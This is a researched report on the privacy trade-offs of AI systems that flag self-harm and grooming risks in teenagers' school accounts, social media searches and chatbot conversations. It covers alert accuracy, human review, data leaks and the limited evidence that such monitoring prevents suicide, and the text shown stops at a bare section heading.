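# Privacy safeguards for AI systems that detect risks to teenagers from their personal data

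## What does AI risk detection for teenagers read, and who receives its alerts?

Risk detection for teenagers is the automated analysis of their online activity for signs of danger. The danger is usually self-harm, bullying or grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust in order to sexually abuse them. Schools were early customers. O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025) note in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* that American schools have bought more of this software every year since 2013. Social networks and AI chatbot companies have since built their own systems, and some now notify parents when a teenager seems to be in trouble.

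These systems use intimate data, which includes private messages, searches, images and chatbot conversations, as well as anything a system infers from them about a person's health, sexuality or relationships. People who favour detection point out that some teenagers in a crisis tell nobody, and that the adults around them may not know. The privacy objection is that, because these teenagers tell nobody, software can find them only by going through what all teenagers write and what other people write to them.

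### A sentence in a school document

In 2024, the school district of Vancouver, Washington, agreed to pay $328,036 over three school years for software from Gaggle, a company that monitors about six million students in roughly 1,500 districts. *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) reported that the software had flagged more than 1,000 documents in Vancouver for suicide. Suppose that a student there opens a document on her school laptop at night and types that she wants to die. The article and Gaggle's own description of its service show how her sentence would pass from one reader to the next.

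The document is already in an account that the district controls. Gaggle scans that account 24 hours a day, whether the student logs in on the school laptop or a personal device. According to Gaggle's *Student Trust and Privacy Center*, the scan covers email, documents, calendar entries and chats, including what students receive as well as what they write. A cousin who emails the student is therefore a conversation partner, the other person in a monitored exchange, and has probably never agreed to any analysis. The company contradicts itself on web browsing. It denies monitoring web browsers in one answer but lists activity in Safari, Edge and Chrome in another. Vancouver's alerts did include searches, such as "Why does my boyfriend hit me?"

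Up to this point, no one at Gaggle has to have looked at anything. The text now goes through a classifier, a model that assigns a message, image or conversation to a category such as "self-harm risk". Gaggle combines machine learning with lists of keywords. Classifiers commonly produce a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which a text is flagged. A low cut-off catches more students in danger but also produces more false positives, which are alerts about someone who is not at risk. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. If a counsellor receives 20 alerts and five concern students in real danger, precision is 25 per cent. Vancouver's false positives included an essay about the importance of consent and a short story with a mildly violent scene. Staff called the story's author into the principal's office.

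When the classifier flags the document, the system saves a screenshot, creating a second record of the sentence outside the student's file. A Gaggle employee opens the screenshot, reads the surrounding text and either dismisses the flag or passes it to a colleague, who decides its category and urgency. If the student wrote in a language other than English, the reviewers can send the text through a translation service. Gaggle says it anonymises all student information. It can do so only partly, because an alert has to name the student to be useful, and a page from a diary may identify its author without a name.

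Gaggle emails contacts chosen by the district, such as a principal, a counsellor or the superintendent, about concerns that can wait. An employee telephones them about urgent ones. Gaggle asks the police for a welfare check only if three attempts to reach the contacts fail and a child's life appears to be in imminent danger. It registers sexually explicit images of children with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, and tells the district that an image exists without sending it. Parents hear from the district, not from Gaggle. A Vancouver counsellor told Bryan and Lurye that staff contact parents immediately in about half of cases.

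A tiny share of scanned items can involve a large share of students, because each student produces many items in a year. Gaggle says that 0.0036 per cent of the items it scans are incidents an adult needs to know about, and that it requests a police check in 0.41 per cent of those incidents. The company has also put one year's volume at about 10 billion items. If these figures describe the same year, they imply about 360,000 incidents and nearly 1,500 requests to the police. Between October 2023 and October 2024, nearly 2,200 Vancouver students, about a tenth of the district's enrolment, were the subject of at least one alert.

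Gaggle keeps material that shows no threat, such as harmless homework, for 30 days before deleting it. It keeps incident records until the student graduates or withdraws, the district ends its contract, or the district asks for a full purge, so something a student writes at 13 can stay on file until they leave school.

Anyone with a link to one of Vancouver's screenshots could open it without a password. The district accidentally gave reporters such links when it answered a records request, along with almost 3,500 documents that still showed students' names. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours. It keeps the links open until then so that a school official who gets an alert on a phone late at night can respond quickly.

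That dispute is about data minimisation, the principle of collecting, showing and keeping only the data needed for a stated purpose. A counsellor judging a suicide threat at midnight needs to see the words at once, but it is harder to explain why that purpose requires a link that works for anyone who has it.

### Schools beyond Vancouver

Gaggle is one company in a market about which outsiders know rather little. O'Daffer and her two colleagues, all at the University of California San Diego, searched public procurement records and an index of educational technology for companies that monitor students and tie alerts to individual names. They started with 169 candidates and ended with 14. Two coders then recorded what each company's website had advertised between February and June 2024. O'Daffer and colleagues found that:

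- 12 of the 14 companies monitored students around the clock, at any location outside school;
- 10 reported using AI to flag activity, while the other four advertised automated alerts without explaining the method;
- 6 reported a human team that reviews the alerts.

The last figure is probably too low, because the coding counts Gaggle as having no human reviewers. Gaggle's *K-12 Online Safety Management Software* advertises human review for every alert, and Bryan and Lurye describe the reviewers' work. Even if seven companies use human reviewers, half the market would seem to send alerts straight from the software to school staff. In those cases, the first person to read a false positive is someone who knows the student and has power over her.

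The companies also vary in what they monitor. Twelve scanned communications such as email and shared documents, 11 covered searches and browsing, and seven covered social media. Five reported monitoring at least some activity on phones and computers that students own, and six reported monitoring at least some on personal accounts. O'Daffer and colleagues infer that a teenager whose only computer belongs to the school is monitored more closely than a classmate who has her own laptop. Twelve companies give administrators a dashboard for tracking alerts, which also makes the records visible there.

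Risk detection systems also read teenagers' conversations with AI chatbots. Gaggle sells web monitoring that covers students' chats with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini and supplies screen captures of them. If a student confides in ChatGPT on a school laptop, two separate systems may therefore check the conversation, Gaggle's and that of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Gaggle would alert the school and OpenAI might alert a parent, possibly without either company knowing about the other's involvement.

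O'Daffer and colleagues acknowledge that all their figures rest on marketing material. One company, Sergeant Laboratories, had published almost nothing and declined to tell them more. The researchers had no audit right, which is the power of a customer, regulator, researcher or affected person to inspect how a system works and what it has done. Without one, an outsider cannot tell whether a person looks at a company's alerts before a school receives them.

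### Alerts from social platforms

Social platforms hold different information about a teenager than a school account does, including friendships, photographs and private searches. They use two main techniques to detect risks in it, hash matching and classifiers. With hash matching, a service computes a digital fingerprint of a file and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. If a photograph doesn't match, the service learns only that it is not on the list. Hash matching can't detect uncatalogued abuse images, suicidal posts or grooming conversations, because they have no known fingerprint to match. Finding these takes a classifier, which has to analyse the content itself and will sometimes get it wrong.

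Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) describes alerts that Instagram, which Meta owns, sends to parents about their teenager's searches. Instagram sends an alert when a teenager tries a few times within a short period to search for phrases that promote suicide or self-harm, phrases that suggest the teenager wants to self-harm, or plain terms such as "suicide". Instagram already blocks these searches and shows helplines instead, but it now also notifies the parent in the app and by email, text message or WhatsApp. The message tells the parent about the repeated searches and offers advice on how to talk to the teenager about suicide and self-harm. Meta's description of the process doesn't mention human review.

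Only parents who use Instagram's supervision tools receive the alerts. Meta notified both these parents and their teenagers before turning the alerts on. It introduced the alerts in four English-speaking countries in early 2026 and had extended them to supervising parents worldwide by 13 August. It added them to Facebook at the end of October, as Bell reported in *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* (2026).

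Meta acknowledges that it will sometimes notify parents without real cause, and it calls this the right starting point. The company has accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer teenagers at risk. A teenager researching a school essay on suicide prevention could presumably trigger an alert with three or four searches.

### Alerts from chatbots

Searches are short and public in tone. People tell chatbots much more, and the systems that watch those conversations are correspondingly more elaborate.

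OpenAI sends alerts only to a parent who has linked an account with the teenager's, and both have to opt in, Fortune (2026) reported. Either can undo the link at any time, but OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does so. Alerts are on by default while the accounts are linked. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* (late October 2026 version) gives three grounds for an alert. Two apply when a reviewer identifies either a serious self-harm concern or behaviour that may be associated with disordered eating; OpenAI announced the disordered eating ground in August. The third applies when OpenAI closes the teenager's account over conversations about acts of violence. OpenAI began telling parents about these closures in July, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*.

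*Parental controls in ChatGPT*, an earlier OpenAI help page, describes automated systems that first detect worrying prompts and a small team of specially trained reviewers who then look for signs of acute distress. The October version keeps the human review for self-harm and eating disorders. It states that the review may differ for closed accounts but does not explain how.

The parent receives a brief notice giving the type of concern, any action OpenAI has taken on the account, and sources of help. The notice contains no part of the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff cannot supply a transcript if the parent asks. This applies data minimisation to the alert, but not in the same way to the review, in which strangers assess what the teenager wrote. When OpenAI announced the controls in *Building towards age prediction* (2025), it said that it might also involve law enforcement in a rare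 emergency if it could not reach a parent.

In July 2026, Meta began alerting parents about teenagers' conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI. The alerts go to parents who use Instagram supervision in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and Meta plans to extend them to the rest of the world by the end of the year. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026), a dedicated AI system looks for chats in which a teenager refers to self-harm, even subtly, and a person then reviews every flagged chat. If the teenager's intention is still unclear, Meta alerts the parent. The company promises to include expert advice with the alert but does not specify how much of the chat, if any, the parent sees.

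Meta is also building a system to contact the emergency services when a conversation with Meta AI suggests an imminent risk of suicide. The system will cover adults as well as teenagers. Meta already contacts the emergency services about Facebook and Instagram posts that suggest the same risk, and did so more than 19,000 times worldwide in 2025.

Even without any sign of danger, supervising parents can also see the topics that their teenager has raised with Meta AI over the past seven days, as Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) explains. Meta groups the topics into categories, such as "mental health" within "Health and Wellbeing". A topic appears even when the chatbot refused to answer. Parents see general subjects and not the exact messages, according to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*. Supervision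 separately shows them whom the teenager has chatted with during the week, which also discloses something about those people.

Companies can use the same conversations for purposes unrelated to safety. Purpose limitation is the rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. One example of why the rule matters is a ChatGPT setting that determines whether OpenAI may use a linked teenager's conversations to improve its models. OpenAI's parental-controls page listed the default as off in its August 2026 version and as on in its October version. A parent can change the setting, but a family that linked accounts to get the alerts may never check it.

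### Age prediction and the adults it analyses

A chatbot company can apply its rules for teenagers only if it knows which users are teenagers, and many people give a false date of birth. OpenAI uses an age prediction model to estimate from an account's behaviour whether its owner is under 18. It announced the system in January 2026 in *Our approach to age prediction*. The signals included the account's age, the times of day it was used, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. A later help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user discusses.

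The model has to analyse adults as well as minors to tell them apart. Its estimate can also change, so OpenAI may move someone who has used the adult version for years to ChatGPT for Teens, which has extra restrictions on sensitive content. When OpenAI is unsure, it defaults to the teenage version. An adult placed there by mistake has a more limited service until the error is corrected.

To correct a wrong age prediction, an adult must give another kind of data to Persona, an outside verification company. Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. It deletes the images within seven days and passes OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops running age prediction on the account, so adults who dislike having their habits analysed can use verification to end it. OpenAI also gives an email address for objections.

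The system can also mistake a minor for an adult and leave them in the adult version, without the protections for teenagers. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which also found that parent alerts did not reliably arrive, tested accounts that were registered as adults and used over many days. None of them switched to the teen version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The test covered too few accounts to measure the overall error rate, but it shows that analysing every user's behaviour can fail to identify a minor who states her age.

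Other companies use the same kind of inference to keep minors out. Anthropic offers its chatbot, Claude, only to adults and disables accounts that show signs of use by a minor, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026).

### Tools that parents install and tools that teenagers run

With a parental-control app, the parent chooses the monitoring and receives its results directly. The app might forward every message, or it might run a classifier and show the parent only the messages it flags. The second design exposes less to the parent, but the software still has to process the whole conversation. In both designs, the teenager's friends lose some privacy even though neither they nor their parents chose the monitoring.

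Home and school monitoring overlap. Six of the 14 school companies that O'Daffer and colleagues studied offered a companion platform where parents can see their child's information and alerts. One of them, Bark, gave schools its basic service for free and sold parents a more detailed platform. A document that a student wrote for class can then reach both school staff and parents, who would react to it quite differently. Unlike Bark, Gaggle sells only to schools and districts.

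When teenagers run a detection tool themselves, they see the warning first and decide whether anyone else should see it. MOSafely, a research dashboard where young people review risks in their own accounts, works this way. Some commercial products partly do the same. ChatGPT for Teens cautions users who are about to upload a private or sensitive image (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Securly, one of the school companies, advertised a feature that detects harassing language as a student types and prompts the student to reconsider before sending. A company or school still runs these systems, but the teenager gets the warning first and can act on it.

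A teenager can also use a monitoring tool to reach an adult. Susan Enfield, a former superintendent of the Highline district near Seattle, told Bryan and Lurye about a middle-school student, possibly a trafficking victim, who knew that a staff member was reading what Gaggle flagged and wrote with that reader in mind to ask for help. The case is a strong example of how monitoring can help someone who has no safer way to ask, and it worked because the student knew who would read the message.

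### What a risk score discloses

Much of what these systems produce is information the teenager never typed. Four of the companies in the study by O'Daffer and colleagues generated a "wellness" or "risk" score for each student, which administrators could view by individual, class, year group or school. A score is a gain for privacy in one respect, because an administrator who sees it has not read the diary, just as a parent who gets OpenAI's notice has not read the chat.

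But a reader may draw several conclusions from a message, while a score is already a conclusion. A student who searches for symptoms of depression at one in the morning might be worried about herself or a friend, or might have an assignment due. A high self-harm score leaves out those possibilities and amounts to a claim about her health. If the claim is true, it may expose something she has told no one, which reveals more than any single search did. If it is false, the mistake is harder to catch than a false alarm over a text. Anyone who opened the Vancouver short story could see that it was fiction, but a colleague looking at a column of scores could not.

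Risk scores can also draw on data that hardly seem private on their own, such as hours of use or changes in routine. A teenager who avoids writing about her state of mind may therefore still be given a score for it. If she later deletes a document that raised her score, the score may stay the same. She can't ask anyone to correct it unless she knows it exists.

Category labels have a milder version of the same problem. A parent who sees "mental health" among the week's topics on Meta AI cannot tell whether the teenager was in distress or doing psychology homework.

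## How often is it right, and does it prevent harm?

Reading a teenager's private writing is easier to defend if it keeps teenagers safe. Students lose privacy for no benefit if the software mostly flags the wrong ones, or if nobody helps those it rightly flags. The case for detection therefore needs evidence that alerts are accurate and that adults' responses prevent harm. Researchers have some evidence on accuracy but very little on prevention.

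### Why a rare danger produces many false alarms

In a hypothetical district with 100,000 students, software catches 80 per cent of the students at risk and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. These figures do not describe a real product.

If 1 per cent of 100,000 students are at risk, the software catches 800 of those 1,000 students and misses 200. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 99,000, which adds 990 false positives. Only 800 of the 1,790 alerts are correct, so precision is about 45 per cent. If only 0.1 per cent of students are at risk, the same software produces 80 true alerts and 999 false ones, and precision falls to about 7 per cent. The software's error rates are the same in both cases, but in the second there are far fewer at-risk students to find and about as many false positives.

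In general, if *p* is the share of students at risk, *s* the share of those students that the software catches, and *f* the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags, then:

precision = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Raising the cut-off for an alert makes flags somewhat more accurate, but the software misses more students at risk. Suppose a stricter setting halves the false flags to 0.5 per cent but catches only 60 per cent of students at risk. In the 0.1 per cent case, precision would rise from about 7 to about 11 per cent, but the software would miss 40 of every 100 students at risk instead of 20.

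Precision depends heavily on the definition of "at risk". In a 2019 survey, 18.8 per cent of American high-school students said they had seriously considered attempting suicide (cited in Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021, *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*). If the imaginary district counted all such students as at risk, and the software still caught 80 per cent of them, precision would be about 95 per cent, and the software would flag nearly one student in six. A company can therefore report high precision for "students with suicidal thoughts" even if the same alerts have very low precision for "students about to attempt suicide". The same arithmetic applies to scanning private messages for grooming.

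### What human review changes

Now suppose the district's supplier employs reviewers, who dismiss 90 per cent of the false positives and mistakenly dismiss 5 per cent of the true alerts. These rates are invented too.

| | 1% at risk | 0.1% at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Students whose writing reviewers read | 1,790 | 1,079 |
| True alerts sent to the school | 760 | 76 |
| False alerts sent to the school | 99 | 100 |
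| Precision before review | about 45% | about 7% |
| Precision after review | about 88% | about 43% |
| Students at risk whom the school never hears about | 240 | 24 |

Human review makes the alerts that reach the school much more accurate. Reviewers can't find at-risk students the software missed, however, and they wrongly dismiss a few it caught. Review also reduces privacy in a way the precision figure doesn't measure. In the 0.1 per cent case, strangers read the writing of 999 students who were not at risk, and probably some of their friends' messages too. Without reviewers, though, all 999 false alerts would go straight to school staff, and many teenagers might prefer to have a stranger read their writing.

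The tradeoff between privacy and precision in human review depends on who the reviewers are and how carefully they read. Students in Lawrence, Kansas, allege in a lawsuit that Gaggle outsources its reviews to third-party contractors, according to the AI Incident Database. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, one critic asked how many chats OpenAI flags and reviews each day, how many people review them, and how long they spend on each. Hurried reviewers would still see teenagers' private material but would screen out fewer false alarms.

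Software can also check with the student before it alerts anyone else. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a chatbot for schools that screens everything students type to it. When it detects possible danger, it asks the student whether that is correct. If the student confirms a severe problem, the chatbot gives a standard questionnaire about suicide risk, refers the student to a crisis line, helps write a safety plan and notifies school staff. If the student says no, a member of the company's clinical team reviews the chat within 24 hours. A student who was joking can say so, but a person still reads the chat. Without that review, the system would accept every denial, including those from students afraid of being found out.

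### False alarms in district records

Companies seldom publish their false-alarm rates, so the best figures come from districts that kept count. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reported an Associated Press analysis of records from the Lawrence school district. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework.

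These are presumably the false alarms that remained after Gaggle's reviewers had checked the alerts. Some were easy to recognise as mistakes when checked. Gaggle flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". It also flagged pictures from a photography class as nudity and automatically deleted them from the students' accounts. The students could prove the mistake only because some had kept copies. The district later adjusted its settings to reduce false alerts.

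Officials may have kept some of the remaining third of alerts open because of a milder worry, and they may have dismissed a student who really was in trouble, so that third doesn't show how many students were in danger. Lawrence officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Even 60 such threats would be only 5 per cent of 1,200 alerts, if both figures covered the same period. A school board member defended the trade-off as serving "the greater good", and a district that believes it has stopped several dozen suicides or attacks could reasonably accept hundreds of wasted phone calls, though the students whose work it examined by mistake may see this differently.

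The wasted calls also take time from the people who have to answer the real ones. The Lawrence Journal-World reported nearly 190 alerts in the first weeks after launch, many of them outside school hours. The superintendent acknowledged that staff had been unprepared and overwhelmed.

In Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 students, officers said that the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. They said these led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations for psychiatric evaluation, or about one for every seven alerts. These figures show that the authorities took many of the alerts very seriously, but not what the doctors concluded or whether the students were better off afterwards.

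Other evidence is more anecdotal. Reason (2024) summarised a New York Times investigation in which students, parents and administrators at a Missouri school described false alarms as common. The software had flagged messages about hunting trips and historical research into the Ku Klux Klan.

A district can count its false alarms because someone receives each alert, but it has no record of the students the software missed. To estimate how many were missed, researchers would also have to find out how unflagged students were doing.

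### The RAND interviews

*Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk*, published in RAND Health Quarterly in 2024, is a preliminary examination of how schools use these systems and what people think of them. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, reviewed existing evidence and interviewed dozens of school staff, parents and others.

Some of the better evidence for detection comes from the interviews. According to K-12 Dive, school staff and health care providers described cases in which an alert identified a student at imminent risk of suicide whom the school's other programmes would not have found. Those cases counter the objection that the software only gives schools information they already have. They don't show how often this happens, because people remember a rescue much better than repeated false alarms.

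The RAND researchers wrote in an essay for Time that no study had followed up flagged students to see which of them really were at risk, or counted the at-risk students whom the programs failed to flag. They added that no one had documented whether flagged students went on to receive care. In January 2025, the American Academy of Pediatrics similarly called the technology promising but the data too limited to show how well it identifies students at risk of suicide.

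### The Bark study

Sumner and colleagues had much more data than the RAND researchers. They worked at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and at Bark, whose software then covered more than five million children in American schools. Using records from July 2019 to May 2020, they compared 227 students who had triggered a severe suicide or self-harm alert with 1,135 who had not. They matched each flagged student to five others at the same school who had come under monitoring on the same day and used their accounts about as much.

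Bark had already detected more bullying, depression, violence and sexual content, among other things, in the flagged students' accounts than in other students' accounts. The odds of a severe alert rose with the number of kinds of material detected. For students with at least five of the eight kinds, the odds were about 79 times those of students with none, with a plausible range of 34 to 180 times.

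The outcome in this study was a severe alert from Bark's own software, triggered by statements suggesting an imminent or recent suicide attempt or self-harm. Trained reviewers confirmed that the students were writing about themselves, but Sumner and colleagues didn't check the alerts against hospital records, clinical interviews or deaths. The eight warning signs were also Bark alerts, so the study shows that some Bark alerts tend to come before others. A student who was suffering but told no one, or who confided only through a friend's personal phone, would have been counted as healthy in the comparison group.

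The study could not measure precision because the researchers chose five comparison students for every flagged one. In a real school, unflagged students outnumber flagged students by far more than five to one.

Sumner and colleagues state that accuracy is above 95 per cent for severe alerts but do not describe how this was tested. Accuracy normally means the share of all classifications that are correct, and it can be nearly useless when the danger is rare. In the 0.1 per cent example above, software that never flagged anyone would be 99.9 per cent accurate. The software in that example classifies about 99 per cent of students correctly, even though 93 per cent of its alerts are wrong.

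Bark's figure probably refers to flagged items only. The comparison students averaged about 2,300 recorded emails, document actions and web activities each, so a 5 per cent error rate across all of these would mean about 115 mistakes per student. To wrongly flag no more than 1 per cent of such students, software could make only about one false flag in every 230,000 activities. If 95 per cent of severe alerts are correct in the sense that the student really wrote about harming herself, that is a good result for a text classifier, but rereading the text can't establish whether she was in danger.

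The findings also raise a privacy concern. If danger is easiest to detect from a combination of signals, a company has a reason to build a long record of each student's profanity, sexual content and sad messages, most of which would never justify an alert by themselves.

### Tests of ChatGPT's parental alerts

Outsiders can test a chatbot more easily than a school system, because they can open an account, pose as a teenager and wait for the alert. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, also tested ChatGPT's age prediction. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (October 2026) contains the institute's full results.

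After ChatGPT for Teens launched in August, testers sent 450 prompts from the account of a supposed 13-year-old linked to a parent. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of them warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline. The parent received two alerts, one about suicide and self-harm and one about disordered eating. Each arrived within an hour of testing on that topic. Neither included the time of the conversation, and the parent received no more alerts as the testers continued.

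The prompts all came from one account, and a prompt that calls for a hotline number doesn't always call for a message to a parent, so this result shouldn't be read as two successes in 450 attempts, or in 251. A parent who has learned that her child is discussing suicide may not need to hear it 100 times. But a parent who gets one undated notice and then nothing more could easily conclude that the crisis has passed.

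A smaller test had more worrying results. The testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent, and posed as four teenagers, two with eating disorders and two who spoke of suicide or self-harm. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All of them contained explicit disclosures, but no parent received an alert.

Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history of sensitive conversations than on how serious any one disclosure is. If so, a teenager who has spent months using ChatGPT for homework and then mentions suicide for the first time may get no more protection than a new user.

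OpenAI disputes the assessment. It told Tech Times UK (*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026) that linking a parent's account can take several hours because it first checks the adult's identity. A mistake in that check could alert the wrong adult, or an abuser, to a teenager's crisis. OpenAI says it has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour once the accounts are linked. It also objected that much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched, which is true of an earlier run but not of the 450 prompts.

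Common Sense Media replied that some of its new accounts had been linked for more than three hours, the approximate delay OpenAI had given it, and others for less. It did not say how many fell into each group. The missing alerts were therefore a real failure for at least some accounts. The explanation about account history is still a guess, because the new accounts also used the free version of ChatGPT, while the account that received the two alerts was paid. Someone could test the explanation by running the same conversations on accounts linked for at least a day, half with a history of sensitive topics and half without.

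The alerts seem to have become faster. According to Engadget, Common Sense Media found in November 2025 that they took 24 hours or more. In the summer of 2026, a run of 990 prompts before the launch produced two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the other three days after it. Both alerts in the later run came within an hour.

Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin also found that alerts were patchy. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) tested seven kinds of risk on a simulated child's account. Conversations about physical harm produced the most alerts, but only intermittently. Fraud, hate speech, malware and privacy violations produced none, which is consistent with OpenAI's policy because it doesn't list them as grounds for an alert. Ersoz and colleagues recommend that OpenAI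 expand the list, but this would also mean reporting teenagers to their parents more often.

Both teams mainly looked for alerts that failed to arrive. Neither estimated how often parents receive an alert about a teenager who is fine, so the precision of ChatGPT's alerts is still unknown outside OpenAI.

### Counting lives saved

Companies that sell monitoring to schools claim that it prevents harm, which is a much stronger claim than that its alerts are accurate. Gaggle said it had saved 1,408 lives in a single year, according to *Privacy Group Cautions Schools on Technology That Flags Children at Risk* (Herold, 2021). GoGuardian (2025) estimated that Beacon, its product for detecting suicide risk, had "prevented" 18,623 students from physical harm since March 2020.

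Gaggle counted cases in which a district reported that a life had been saved, the flagged text contained a "clear and definitive" suicide plan, or both. A student who writes out a plan is in serious danger, and it is valuable for a school to reach her that night. But we can't tell from a count of plans how many of those students would have died without the alert. Some would have told a friend or changed their minds, and some may have had a parent who was already worried.

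GoGuardian's figure of 18,623 is weaker. According to the company's own footnote, it is the number of at-risk students Beacon notified schools about. The company counts every such alert as harm prevented, which assumes that each student would otherwise have come to harm and that every school's response worked.

Gaggle's supporters also cite a survey, described in MuckRock's *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*, in which school and district leaders credited safety platforms with preventing a median of one suicide for every 200 students over two years. Applied to the roughly six million students Gaggle now monitors, that rate would mean 30,000 suicides prevented in two years, or about ten times Gaggle's own annual count. Administrators can't know how many deaths the alerts prevented, though they can accurately report that they found the alerts useful.

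The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reported that the school district in Neosho, Missouri, had averaged two student suicides a year before it adopted Beacon. GoGuardian says the district then went four years without one. If the earlier average had continued, about eight deaths would have been expected in that time, and the probability of none occurring by chance would have been less than one in a thousand.

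Something probably did change in Neosho, but the software may not have been the cause. GoGuardian says the district's suicide rate had earlier reached 30 times the national average. Places often buy prevention tools after several unusually bad years, and rates tend to fall after such periods regardless of what was bought. The company acknowledges that the district also introduced community programmes to meet students' physical and emotional needs.

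The United States also launched 988, a three-digit number for its mental health crisis line, in July 2022. Fortune (2026) reported a study that found 11 per cent fewer suicide deaths among teenagers and young adults over the next two and a half years than researchers had projected. That finding has the same weakness as Neosho's, since it compares what happened with an estimate of what would have happened. But it illustrates that many things can lower a suicide rate at the same time.

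*What Do We Know About the Edtech Services That Watch Students?* (Mollenkamp, 2025) reports that four of the largest monitoring companies responded with anecdotes and testimonials when a 2022 Senate investigation raised questions about them. *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* reports that alerts in Vancouver often helped counsellors reach students who might otherwise have struggled in silence. These accounts support the claim that monitoring sometimes brings help to a student who needs it, but not the larger claim that it has saved 1,408 lives.

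An alert is also useful only if someone can act on it. The Future of Privacy Forum (2021), a think tank in Washington, urged schools to have enough mental health staff and a response plan before they acquire the software. GoGuardian notes that over half of public schools report too little mental health staff or funding, and offers this as a reason to buy Beacon. But a school with no counsellor available may learn that a student is suicidal and have little help to offer her.

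### Does monitoring reduce suicide?

No published randomised trial appears to have tested whether monitoring teenagers with AI reduces self-harm or suicide. The closest study is a 2025 preprint, *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*. It compares youth suicide between 2018 and 2022 in two groups of American counties: 65 with sustained use of Beacon and 1,236 controls.

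They used a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change in an outcome in places that adopted the software and subtracts the change over the same years in places that did not. The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a national rise in suicide. The remainder is the effect of the software, provided that the outcome would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups.

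Before the pandemic, the two groups had similar suicide rates. In 2021 and 2022, the average rate was 26.4 per cent lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for demographics and region. This is better evidence than a count of alerts, because it measures deaths and has a comparison group. A national change such as 988 would have reached both sets of counties, so it can't easily explain the gap.

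However, the assumption of parallel movement is hard to defend for these years. During the pandemic, counties differed in their school closures and in how much money they had for counsellors. Districts that bought Beacon and kept using it may also have taken mental health more seriously in other ways. Selecting counties with sustained use makes this more likely, since districts where the programme went badly might have dropped it.

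The size of the effect is another reason for caution. A county's suicide rate includes young people whose schools don't use Beacon. If Beacon covered half of a county's young people and had no effect on the others, the suicide rate in the covered half would have to fall by about 53 per cent to lower the county's rate by 26.4 per cent. Few people would expect such a large fall from software that only sends alerts.

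The preprint states that "causal inferences are limited". GoGuardian repeated this caution when it publicised the results in May 2025. It also said that "we" had done the analysis, so the company seems to have helped evaluate its own product.

For a fairer test, a state that planned to pay for monitoring in 200 districts could randomly choose 100 to receive it first, then compare emergency visits for self-harm between the two groups a year later. Deaths would be too rare to show a difference that soon. Individual districts could start by recording what happens to each student after an alert, since most already have the students' names. RAND recommended this simpler step, according to CSBA's *New research explores the use of AI tools in identifying students*.

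## What harm can the monitoring itself do?

Monitoring can hurt a teenager even when the alert about her is correct. An alert that correctly detects suicidal thoughts may also reveal to her parents that she is gay, or bring a police officer to her door. Monitoring can also do harm without an alert, because a teenager who expects someone to read her searches may stop searching.

Most documented cases come from American schools, partly because lawsuits and public records requests reveal them. Outsiders have fewer ways to learn what happens after a platform or chatbot company sends an alert.

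### Leaked records

A leak of monitoring records can expose students' private writing. Vancouver's school district accidentally released almost 3,500 student documents, and Bryan and Lurye found that students had written in them about depression, heartbreak, addiction and eating disorders. The files also included poems, college essays and role-play sessions with AI chatbots.

This leak was worse than a leak of ordinary school email because the monitoring software had already picked out the most sensitive pages and saved them. Ordinary school email would probably consist mostly of homework and timetables.

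Bryan and Lurye don't report any misuse of the documents. The district apologised but said it still needed Gaggle to protect students. Andy Meyer, one of its principals, said he didn't think anyone could put a price on that. His argument may justify making the screenshots, but it doesn't justify leaving them unlocked after the emergency has passed. Gaggle has since ended that practice.

The nearest figures on how often such leaks happen cover school data in general. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington non-profit that campaigns for civil liberties online. In the 2024–25 school year, 23 per cent of teachers said their school had suffered a large-scale data breach, and 6 per cent said it had suffered more than one. Some of these breaches may have been small. The examples of large-scale breaches given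 to teachers in the organisation's previous survey, reported in *Out of Step* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2025), ranged from a ransomware attack to a file accidentally shared with other students.

### Telling the wrong person

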